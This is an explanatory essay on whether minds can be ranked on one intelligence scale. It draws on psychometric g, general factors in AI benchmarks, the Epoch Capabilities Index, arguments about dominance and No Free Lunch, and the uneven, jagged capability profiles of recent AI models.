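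Howard Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, objected to relying on these tests at all. In *Frames of Mind* (1983) he proposed seven intelligences, including musical, bodily and interpersonal ones, based on evidence from brain injuries, prodigies and the skills that different cultures value. In 2006 Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon gave 200 adults tests of Gardner's intelligences, which by then numbered eight. The language, logic, spatial, naturalist and interpersonal tests mostly loaded substantially on g, while bodily skill was largely separate. Gardner replied that such tests did not capture what he meant. Correlations can't settle the part of this disagreement that is about which skills should count as intelligence.

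The philosopher Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, makes a broader charge of circularity. Alfred Binet, the French psychologist who built the first intelligence test, wanted its scores to agree with outside judgements such as teachers' assessments. Akbay argues that later researchers refined their definitions, tests and theories mainly against one another. The makers of early thermometers also started with poor instruments and no agreed theory, but as they learned more about heat they built better instruments, which they used to learn still more. In Akbay's view, intelligence researchers never had a comparable theory of what they were measuring, so they built better tests without understanding intelligence any better.

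### What g predicts

The best answer to the charge of circularity is that the scores predict outcomes outside the tests themselves. In 2007 Ian Deary and colleagues compared the reasoning test scores of more than 70,000 English children at age 11 with their national exam results at 16. The general factor in the reasoning tests correlated at 0.81 with the general factor in the exam results, so it accounted for about two-thirds of the variance in overall exam performance.

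The link with work is weaker. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the correlation between general mental ability and job performance at 0.51. Paul Sackett and colleagues re-examined the evidence in 2022 and put it at 0.31. They argued that earlier researchers had overcorrected for the absence of rejected applicants from studies of employees. At 0.31, workers who score one standard deviation above the mean on the test would average about a third of a standard deviation above the mean in job performance. That is useful to an employer hiring hundreds of people, but it only roughly predicts how any one of them will perform.

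Scores also predict how quickly people learn, even near the top of the range. Lubinski's *Education, intelligence, placement, and selection* describes 12-year-olds who took the SAT, an American university entrance exam normally taken at about 17. Those who matched the average university-bound student could learn a full high-school course in three weeks, and those who matched the top 5% could learn twice as much in that time. The first group went on to earn doctorates at about 10 times the ordinary rate, and the second at about 20 times. Lubinski also reports a 1928 study that followed two groups of eight-year-olds, with IQs of around 145 and 165, for three years. The higher-IQ group pulled clearly ahead in reading, arithmetic and science, although the tests were too easy to measure its full lead.

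Critics of g accept much of this. Turkheimer calls it useful for broad predictions such as job performance, and Akbay acknowledges that practical usefulness is the main outside support for the tests. But usefulness doesn't show that g is a single cause, because the total of Thomson's 1,000 independent elements could predict exam results just as well. The evidence supports a limited version of the diagram's first claim, that among people one number summarises a large part of the differences in how well they learn and reason.

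### Why g does not extend to mice and machines

Factor analysis uses only the differences between people in a sample, so it can't detect an ability that they all have to the same degree. Suppose every person could learn a first language equally well. Everyone would get the same score on a test of that ability, so the test would correlate with nothing and have no loading on g. Yet learning a language is one of the most important things a person can do and a mouse can't. g could therefore largely leave out the abilities that separate humans from other animals.

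Intelligence is hard to treat as a single quantity even when comparing generations of people. Cato Unbound summarises the work of James Flynn, who discovered that IQ scores had been rising from one generation to the next. The rise was much larger on some parts of the tests than on others, which we wouldn't expect if people had just gained more of one general ability.

A mouse can't take a vocabulary test. Researchers have looked for general factors within other species, but a factor that ranks mice against other mice doesn't by itself provide a way to convert their scores to human g. A machine can take human tests, but its scores may not mean the same thing. Someone who multiplies large numbers quickly in their head is probably good at other mental tests too, whereas a pocket calculator multiplies faster than anyone but only does arithmetic. Multiplication tests load on g among people, but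 a calculator's score is no evidence about its vocabulary or reasoning. The comparison lacks what test designers call measurement invariance, which requires a score to indicate the same underlying ability in every group that takes the test.

Human g therefore can't by itself place Einstein, a mouse and a machine on one scale. A population of AI models might still have its own general factor. Researchers can look for one by applying Spearman's method to models' results on benchmarks (the standard tests of AI) rather than schoolboys' results in school subjects.

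### General factors in AI benchmark scores

In an early analysis, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 language models, with no single factor dominant. They named the factors comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that comprehension was the largest, accounting for 33% of the variance the tests shared. Comprehension correlated at 0.43 with language modelling and 0.51 with reasoning, so a more general factor could still underlie all three, as with Thurstone's abilities.

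*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found a general factor with an average loading of 0.81. It accounted for about 66% of the variance in the scores, while g usually accounts for closer to half in a varied set of human tests. The study also found a narrower factor for knowledge and for reading and writing.

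More recent models show the pattern even more strongly. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. The paper treats this as evidence for a general capability but also as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing, and that alone can make a factor look general.

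*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports the highest figure, 90%, from 19 models that had all taken the same five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. It used principal component analysis, a related method that gives a larger share because it includes some of the variance specific to each test as well as the variance the tests have in common. In the example of three tests that correlate at 0.5, the first principal component accounts for 67% of the variance and the factor for 50%. With five benchmarks and such high correlations, the difference is only a few percentage points, but 19 models are a very small sample.

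These results could reflect a general ability in AI models, but they could also arise because developers train larger models on more data with more computation, which tends to raise scores on every benchmark at once. In Burnell and colleagues' study, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. Ilić and Gignac also found that models with more parameters scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. They asked whether this factor reflected an ability to solve new problems or achievement that came from training on similar ones.

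Differences in release date can produce a general factor too. Suppose half the models in a sample are old and half are new, and that within each half, skill at mathematics is unrelated to skill at programming. The new models are on average two standard deviations better at both. Across the whole sample, the two skills will correlate at 0.5, and adding a third skill of the same kind will again produce a factor that accounts for half the variance. That factor would come entirely from the improvement between generations, so it would vanish in a sample of only the new models.

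Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ranked models on each benchmark and found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings. Benchmarks of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, agreed almost as well as benchmarks of the same kind, at 0.68 compared with 0.79. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates can raise these correlations. Some benchmarks include models from 2019 to 2025, and models released that far apart will come out in the same order on nearly any test. The correlations would probably be lower among models from a single year.

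Whether a single ability lies behind the scores matters less for forecasting. If more computation and better training methods raise performance on nearly everything, developers don't need a separate breakthrough for each skill, and a single line can fairly summarize how AI improves over time. But benchmark scores would then correlate because of how companies build models, while human test scores correlate for a different reason. AI could therefore improve along that line without ever having the same mix of abilities as the village idiot or Einstein.

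### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known attempt to put AI models on one scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI likens to an IQ test. By mid-2026 it combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. One purpose is to compare models that have no benchmarks in common, which happens because developers stop using old benchmarks once new models score close to 100%.

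The underlying method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced, adapts item response theory, a technique for comparing students who sat different exams. It gives each model a capability and gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. As Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out, the score it expects is

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes with capability around that point. WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. A model needs to gain about 35 points of capability to go from 20% to 80%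 on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an old model scores 30% on an easy benchmark and a newer one scores 80%. On a hard benchmark, the newer model scores 20% and the latest one scores 60%. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, the equation puts the newer model about 22 points above the old one and the latest about 18 points above the newer. The latest model is therefore about 40 points above the old one.

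Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and gives a range of plausible values for each. It then stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, is at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 is at 150. These two points fix the scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for Celsius. The calculation doesn't use a model's release date or the amount of computation used to train it.

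The table lists several models that had the highest score when they came out. The values through Claude Fable 5 are from Epoch AI, and the last is from Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 (anchor) |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (anchor) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155 |
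| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. From then until Epoch AI's analysis of September 2026, the top score on the index rose by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this feature. At that pace, the record would have gone from 162 in June 2026 to about 168 in November. But Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, beating the previous high of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Bogaart and colleagues call the jump notable but say it is only one data point. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since joined Fable 5.2 at the top.

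Small differences between models' scores mean little. Bogaart and colleagues estimate a 72% probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5, and a 99% probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Scores can also change as new results come in. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee had earlier given Astra 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software.

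The ECI can't show whether AI capability is one quantity, because its equation gives each model a single capability and would produce a single ranking even if the benchmarks measured several unrelated skills. The case for using one number rests on the correlations between benchmarks, which have several possible causes. Epoch AI also cautions that a highly specialised model may score low despite being excellent in its own field, and that developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks. A high score also doesn't guarantee good work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

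Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, meaning that in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. That would make it an interval scale, as the diagram's spacing requires. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of the intervals comes from the model's assumptions, as it does with IQ. The scale can in fact be changed without changing the equation's predictions. If every capability and difficulty is divided by 5 and 2 is raised to the power of the result, each 5-point gain becomes a doubling. The equation, rewritten to compare ratios instead of differences, then predicts exactly the same benchmark scores. A rise of 14 points a year is steady growth on the original scale but exponential growth on the new one, by a factor of about seven a year.

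The second scale reflects measured differences in what models can do. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time.

The index also includes no people, because Epoch AI calculates it only from the scores of AI models. Adding the village idiot and Einstein would require assuming that each benchmark is as hard for people as for machines, which is false of long multiplication, for example.

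## Whether minds with many abilities can be ranked at all

Computers easily multiply long numbers that people struggle with, but robots have trouble clearing a table, which people find easy. If minds differ this much in what they find difficult, there may be no definite way to rank some pairs of them, even if each ability is easy to measure. The diagram's second claim, that all minds have a single order, would then be false. Several critics have argued for this, each from different premises.

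### Kelly's case against the ladder

The best-known version of the argument is Kevin Kelly's 2017 essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium. Kelly objects that Bostrom's figure treats intelligence as a single quantity, like loudness, so that a small animal is quiet, a genius is loud and a superintelligence is louder still.

Kelly says that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, such as deduction, spatial reasoning and long-term memory, that each can vary separately, and that no mind leads in all of them. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. He also says that building a mind requires trade-offs, so a mind that does everything will do nothing as well as a specialist. He concludes that no single machine will outperform people at everything they do,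 and that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

He supports this with two comparisons. The first is with the old ladder of species that put humans at the top. He rejects the ladder because every living species has an equally long line of ancestors, which makes a cockroach as highly evolved as a person. That is true, but it only shows that ancestry doesn't rank species. Two animals with equally long histories can still differ in how well they remember or plan. The second comparison is with physical machines. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class can outrun, outlift and outcut people, yet no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. This is better evidence, although it describes what engineers have built so far and not what they could build.

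The computer scientist Ed Felten replied in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He was willing to accept that intelligence has many dimensions, but denied that this makes "smarter" meaningless. His example was center field in baseball, which requires running, throwing, judging pitches, and hitting both accurately and hard. Every major-league center fielder is far better than Felten at all of these, and so is a better player than him however the skills are weighted.

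One reader answered that we know which skills a center fielder needs but have no such list for intelligence. The lack of a list is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to have compared two minds on every dimension. But it doesn't make the comparison meaningless, because one mind could be ahead on every dimension even if nobody has listed them all.

### Dominance

Felten's example depends on dominance. One mind dominates another if it is at least as good in every ability and better in at least one.

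Suppose there are only two abilities, mathematics and navigation. Mind A scores 9 for mathematics and 4 for navigation, B scores 5 and 7, and C scores 9 and 8. To give each mind a single score, let w be the weight on mathematics, somewhere between 0 and 1, and let navigation have the rest:

- A = 9w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 5w
- B = 5w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 2w
- C = 9w + 8(1 − w) = 8 + w

A is ahead of B if w is more than 3/7, and behind if it is less. An accountant and a ship's pilot might reasonably choose weights on opposite sides of 3/7, so whether A is smarter than B depends on who picks the weights. But C is ahead of B by 1 + 3w, which is positive whatever the weight. C also dominates A, because they are level in mathematics and C is better at navigation.

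The same reasoning works for any number of abilities. The difference between two minds' total scores is the weighted sum of their gaps on each ability. If the first mind is at least as good at every ability and better at one or more, that sum is positive for every set of positive weights. If each mind is better at something, some positive weights will put the first ahead and others the second. So all positive weightings agree on which mind ranks higher exactly when one mind dominates the other.

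Dominance also avoids the problem with ordinal scales. Squaring the mathematics scores turns 5 and 9 into 25 and 81, but C is still ahead of B and level with A. Dominance depends only on who is better at each ability, not by how much. For the same reason, it doesn't show how far apart B and C are, so it can support the diagram's order but not its spacing.

But dominance can become very rare as the list of abilities gets longer. If two minds are equally likely to be ahead on each ability, and the abilities are unrelated, the chance that one dominates the other is 1 in 2 for two abilities but only 1 in 512 for ten. Positive correlations, like those that g summarises among people, make dominance more common. Even so, a single exception prevents it, so a person who beats a squirrel at everything except remembering where acorns are buried doesn't dominate the squirrel.

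Bostrom's definition of superintelligence allows for such exceptions, because it requires a machine to outperform people in virtually all domains. Anyone who still ranked people above such a machine would have to give almost all the weight to the few remaining domains, and explain why, say, remembering where acorns are buried matters more than science, medicine and engineering together.

The many dimensions of intelligence therefore don't rule out a machine that is better than people under almost any weighting of them. Of Kelly's premises, only the one about trade-offs could rule it out, because trade-offs might make a mind like C impossible to build.

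### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel dispute the path that many people expect AI to follow, from narrow AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI) at around the human level and then to superintelligence.

They argue that "human level" is a poor milestone. It moves, because people stopped treating chess as a peak of intellect once machines had mastered it. It is vague, because even narrow systems outperform people at something. It also makes the strengths of one species the standard for all minds, when a standard based on dolphins' echolocation would be equally justified. People learn to speak easily, but they read slowly, forget quickly and can't work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

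Their other main premise is that any weighting of goals and environments is arbitrary. They also argue that a language model's high score on an IQ test is weak evidence that it can do anything else, because abilities that go together in people may not do so in a machine.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that AI is likely to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with failures that few people would share. They contrast this with familiar intelligence, which resembles ours in its behaviour or its inner workings. One of their examples of strange intelligence is an image-recognition program that mislabels a photograph after researchers alter it in ways no person would notice. They compare such errors to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that they lack general intelligence. On a single scale, though, a program that mistook a strawberry for a toy poodle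 might seem to rank far below us.

The philosopher Susan Schneider describes chatbots as "savant systems", which far exceed people in some areas and fall well short in others. She calls an AI a "strict AGI" if its behaviour on ordinary cognitive tasks is indistinguishable from a normal person's, so today's chatbots would have to get worse at some things to qualify. She warns against expecting a strict AGI before superintelligence arrives.

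Someone who believes minds can be ranked on a single line can still accept Schneider's warning, because a machine could pass the human level overall without ever having a human mix of abilities, just as hikers who climb a mountain by different routes all pass three-quarters of its height. Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further than Schneider and deny that there is a well-defined summit or three-quarters mark.

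Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is strong against the claim that any two minds can be ranked, but it leaves many comparisons intact. They accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If nearly all plausible measures can give the same result there, they could also all rank some future machine as more capable than people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that this will happen, because they expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI has a different architecture from ours. But that expectation doesn't follow from intelligence having many dimensions. A calculator's architecture is nothing like a brain's, yet people have no advantage left over calculators in arithmetic.

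### Whether people are specialists

In December 2025, two prominent AI researchers argued in public about whether humans have general intelligence. *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, from the news site The Decoder, describes the exchange. LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is "simply an illusion". He said people are terrible at chess, for example, because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

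Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, is the ability to do well across all the environments a computer could simulate. Hassabis used general intelligence to mean the ability to learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He argued that brains and large AI models both have this ability because they are approximately Turing machines, the idealised computers that can run any program. He also found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, invented chess.

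LeCun and three colleagues set out their side more fully in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that evolution made people good at what their survival required. This would explain Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers have more trouble with tasks people find easy, such as walking, than with tasks people find hard, such as chess. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the best chess player in history, but writing a program that beats him is no longer very hard. LeCun and his colleagues conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that people feel their intelligence is general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

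They reply to Hassabis that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They are right that his kind of generality is too weak a standard for ranking minds. A home computer from the 1980s could also run any program if it had unlimited time and memory. The difference between it and a modern machine, or between a mouse and Einstein, is how much each can do with limited resources.

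However, a machine could still surpass people even if they are specialists. Their abilities would then cover only a small range of tasks, and a machine could be better at all of them. Goldfeder and colleagues even propose this as a goal for AI research. Their "superhuman adaptable intelligence" could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and could learn useful tasks they can't. It need not be good at everything at once, but copies that each learned a different field, such as medicine or law, could together outperform people across the whole range.

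One proposal is to measure intelligence by how quickly a system learns new skills. This improves on an endless checklist of tasks, but it still doesn't place all minds on a single scale. One system may learn languages faster while another learns to handle tools faster, so comparing them overall still requires deciding how much each skill counts.

### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It is the most precise argument for unavoidable trade-offs. The theorem concerns methods that search for the best of a finite set of options by trying them one at a time, without trying any option twice. For any two such methods, a₁ and a₂,

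Σ P(values found | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(values found | f, m, a₂), summed over every problem f

Here a problem f is one way of assigning values to the options, m is the number of options tried so far, and P is the probability of finding a particular series of values. Neither method does better than the other across all possible problems, so any advantage on some problems comes with an equal disadvantage on the rest.

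A similar result for prediction is easy to check by hand. Suppose a program sees the first three digits of a four-digit sequence of 0s and 1s and has to guess the last. Whatever the first three digits are, the fourth can be 0 or 1, and the guess matches exactly one of those. Every rule for guessing is therefore right for 8 of the 16 possible sequences.

Now suppose the world produces only 0000, 1111, 0101 and 1010. A program that repeats the last digit if the previous two match, and switches if they differ, is right every time. A program that does the opposite is always wrong, and one that always repeats the last digit is right half the time. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't show that the programs do equally well in this world, because it gives equal weight to all 16 sequences, including the 12 that never occur.

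The real world is much more like the second case. Objects keep their shape, seasons return and the same physical laws hold everywhere, whereas nearly all the problems in the theorem's average have no pattern to learn. If the theorem ruled out ranking real minds, it would also rule out ranking Einstein above a mouse or a coin, since all three do equally well across all possible problems. A reader made the same point about lizards in reply to an essay by Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who had used the theorem to argue against superintelligence.

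Hoel's essay, first published in 2017 and now on The Intrinsic Perspective, anticipated part of this objection. He recognised that the theorem covers all possible problems without considering how likely each one is, so he relied on a broader "No Free Lunch principle", which he thinks applies to evolution, learning and engineering. He thinks evolution could never produce an organism that was hardier than a tardigrade, multiplied faster than bacteria and hunted better than a pack of orcas, because adapting to one environment makes an organism worse suited to others. He expects the same trade-off in minds, and as evidence he cited research in which no simple game-playing AI did well across a whole collection of computer games. In a later note he stood by the principle, but acknowledged that single AI agents had since become good at many tasks and said he expected human-equivalent AI in his lifetime.

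A blogger known as Kaura replied to both Hoel and Kelly in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, arguing that only the abilities useful for predicting and changing the actual world matter here. A machine could be hopeless at everything else, and could give up much that a human brain has to do, such as running on little energy and keeping its owner popular in a small group. Software could also make trade-offs temporary. If a good memory gets in the way of creativity, a person can't turn their memory down for an afternoon, but a program might be able to. Human civilisation already comes fairly close to Hoel's superorganism. Tardigrades can survive conditions that people can't, but people could remove all the tardigrades from a square kilometre if they wanted to, and tardigrades could hardly do the same to people.

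Kaura also pointed out that people who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others, the opposite of what Hoel's principle seems to predict. This is evidence against the idea that every gain in one ability weakens another. It is weaker evidence about the best possible minds, because people might differ mainly in how many harmful mutations they carry. Those mutations would lower several abilities together, but even in a brain without them, improving one ability might still weaken another.

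The critics would need to prove that people are already at the limit of what trade-offs between abilities allow. Suppose limited resources mean that no mind's mathematics and navigation scores can add up to more than 17. C, with 9 and 8, is at that limit, but B's scores add up to only 12, so C can dominate B despite the trade-off. If the limit were 12, B could improve at one ability only by getting worse at the other, and C would be impossible. Neither Kelly nor Hoel shows that people are like B with a limit of 12 rather than B with a limit of 17.

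Specialised machines don't settle whether minds can be ranked either. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that an AI that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry is unlikely to beat a specialist at either task, because finite resources go further on fewer tasks. They cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They acknowledge that learning one task can help with another when the two share some structure, so how much breadth hurts performance varies. But even when specialists always win, they need not be human. Suppose one machine scores 10 for mathematics and 1 for navigation, and another scores 1 and 10. Each beats C at its own speciality, but C still dominates B because the specialists' scores don't affect how those two compare.

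So far, measurements of AI models show progress on several abilities at once. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared 34 models from 10 developers on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software, and GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The scores correlated at 0.72. This doesn't rule out trade-offs, because newer models are usually better at everything. Amin also found that developers shift their emphasis between releases. DeepSeek, for example, moved from models relatively strong in science to models relatively strong in coding. A developer may have to choose which ability to improve most in the next model, but that model can still be better than the last one at both.

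### How uneven current AI is

An uneven profile of abilities, which people in AI often call jagged, is far above human level on some tasks and below it on others. The term "jagged frontier" comes from an experiment with 758 consultants, which *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises. Consultants who used a language model did much better on tasks it could handle, but worse on a task of similar difficulty that it couldn't.

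*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure an AI's whole profile of abilities. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the main hierarchical theory of human abilities, and adapts tests of each for AI. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, so an AGI would score 100.

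| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scores higher than GPT-4 on seven abilities and the same on the other three, so it dominates GPT-4 on this test, and no positive weighting of the ten abilities would put GPT-4 ahead. GPT-5's distance from human level is much less certain, because it depends on which abilities count. GPT-5 scores 97% if only knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics count, and 30% if only vision, speed and the three kinds of memory do. The test also can't show superhuman ability, because a model that far exceeds an educated adult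 at mathematics still gets only 10 points for it.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weightings could be reasonable and recommend reporting the profile along with the total. They warn that a model with 90 points that couldn't store long-term memories would have a kind of amnesia. Developers partly make up for this weakness by letting a model read very long documents or search a database, which can make it look more complete than it is. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, raises a similar problem. A system that scores 90% for speed and nothing for storing memories still earns 9 points, but one can doubt whether it is generally intelligent if it can't retain anything new.

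One response is to combine the scores differently. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses a range of averages, some of which give low scores more weight. The geometric mean, for example, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so GPT-5's zero for storing memories would reduce its total to zero. Combining the range of averages gives GPT-5 about 24%, less than half its original score, even though the ten scores are the same.

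GPT-5 is now more than a year old, and Hendrycks and colleagues list no newer models on their website. More recent tests of particular abilities still find large gaps. *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026) reports results on 85 visual problems, such as counting the tangled loops in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, got 10.6%. Claude Fable 5 got 3.5% despite its strong results in reasoning and coding. For physical work, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a finding that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

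Models also do better on tasks with answers that are easy to check than on open-ended work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models 11 tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including graphic design and research planning. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first place with an average of 65%. The two tests have unrelated scales, so the 33-point difference does not measure the gap between the two kinds of work. But Astra got nearly full marks on one of the hardest mathematics tests and still fell short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks tend to consist of tasks that are easy to grade.

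Newer models have not removed this contrast. The business professor Ethan Mollick tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking it to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941. It built a website covering 35 major works, and he found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, and the second was a children's game that involved ringing bells. The model could fix each problem in minutes, though only after he pointed it out. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, makes a similar complaint about a rival model, GPT-6.2 Astra. He writes that it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

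The leading models also have different strengths from one another. Lee put GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in mathematics but behind it in software engineering, by 164 to 167. Neither model is ahead in both, so which one ranks higher depends on how much weight each field gets. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (November 2026) found similar unevenness when they tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite being weak at software engineering.

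### Whether the gaps are closing

Some of the most striking weaknesses have disappeared within months. ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, to test how well a player copes with novelty and ambiguity. The player has to work out both the rules and the aim. *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reported in March 2026 that people scored 100% and every leading model scored below 1%. Later that year, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. An October issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes similar progress on the strategy video game Slay the Spire. In six months, the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of their runs at the basic difficulty.

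AI has also improved at open-ended work. In an earlier trial at Epoch AI, a researcher tried to hand his own tasks to AI, and it failed all of them. The 65% average came from a larger set of tasks, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but complete failure is no longer typical. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that people still have an advantage in areas such as long projects, real novelty and physical action, but that this advantage is shrinking benchmark by benchmark.

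However, a model can lose many of its weaknesses without its profile becoming more even, because its strengths improve too. In Hendrycks and colleagues' results, the standard deviation of the ten scores, which measures how spread out they are, was slightly higher for GPT-5 (3.1) than for GPT-4 (2.7), although GPT-5 did at least as well on all ten. The true increase may be larger, since the test gives no credit for mathematics beyond the level of an educated adult. Unlike this or any other comparison of gaps, a count of the tasks at which people are still better doesn't depend on the scale. The count is also more useful for deciding whether machines are close to dominating people.

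Even that count depends on who chooses the tasks. Researchers often design new benchmarks around things that current models can't do, because a test that every model passes is of little use. A list of recent benchmarks will therefore make AI look weaker than a random sample of tasks would. Developers then work on those weaknesses, so rapid progress on a famous benchmark may overstate how fast AI's other weaknesses are disappearing.

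### Moravec's rising water

The roboticist Hans Moravec, after whom the paradox is named, offered a different picture in 1998. He imagined human abilities as a landscape and computers as water slowly flooding it. The water had covered the lowlands, such as arithmetic and memorising facts, decades earlier, and was then reaching the foothills of chess and proving theorems. The high peaks were walking, hand-eye coordination and dealing with other people. Moravec expected the water to cover those too within another half-century.

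The landscape describes a machine with uneven abilities better than a line does, because the water rises past one task after another and there is no single moment when AI reaches human level. Felten expected this kind of progress, with machines gradually overtaking people in more and more dimensions. If the water ever covers the highest peak, machines will be better than people at every task on the map and will rank above them however the tasks are weighted.

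Moravec's picture still simplifies machines, because a single water level implies that every AI overtakes people at the same tasks in the same order. The strong correlations between benchmarks make this a fair approximation, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are each ahead of the other in a different field, which a single level for each model can't show. The broad order of tasks has held up well, though. AI can now solve some of the hardest mathematics problems people set it, while robots fail at most housework.

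Each person would also have a slightly different landscape. Physics would be far higher on Einstein's than on the village idiot's, but walking, seeing and handling objects would be about equally high on both. If machines continue to master physics before housework, a machine will overtake Einstein at physics before it overtakes the village idiot at clearing a table, whereas the diagram has it passing the village idiot first.

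## Whether animals can be put in order

Two of the diagram's four labels are animals. The line puts the mouse below the chimpanzee and both below every person, much as European scholars ranked living things for about two thousand years.

### From a ladder to a tree

The great chain of being, or *scala naturae*, was a single ranking of everything that exists. In its medieval form it ran from stones up through plants, animals, people and angels to God. Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, traces the idea to Aristotle and notes that scholars gave it up for good only when they accepted Darwinism. Biologists replaced the chain with a family tree, in which living species are at the tips of the branches and none ranks above another.

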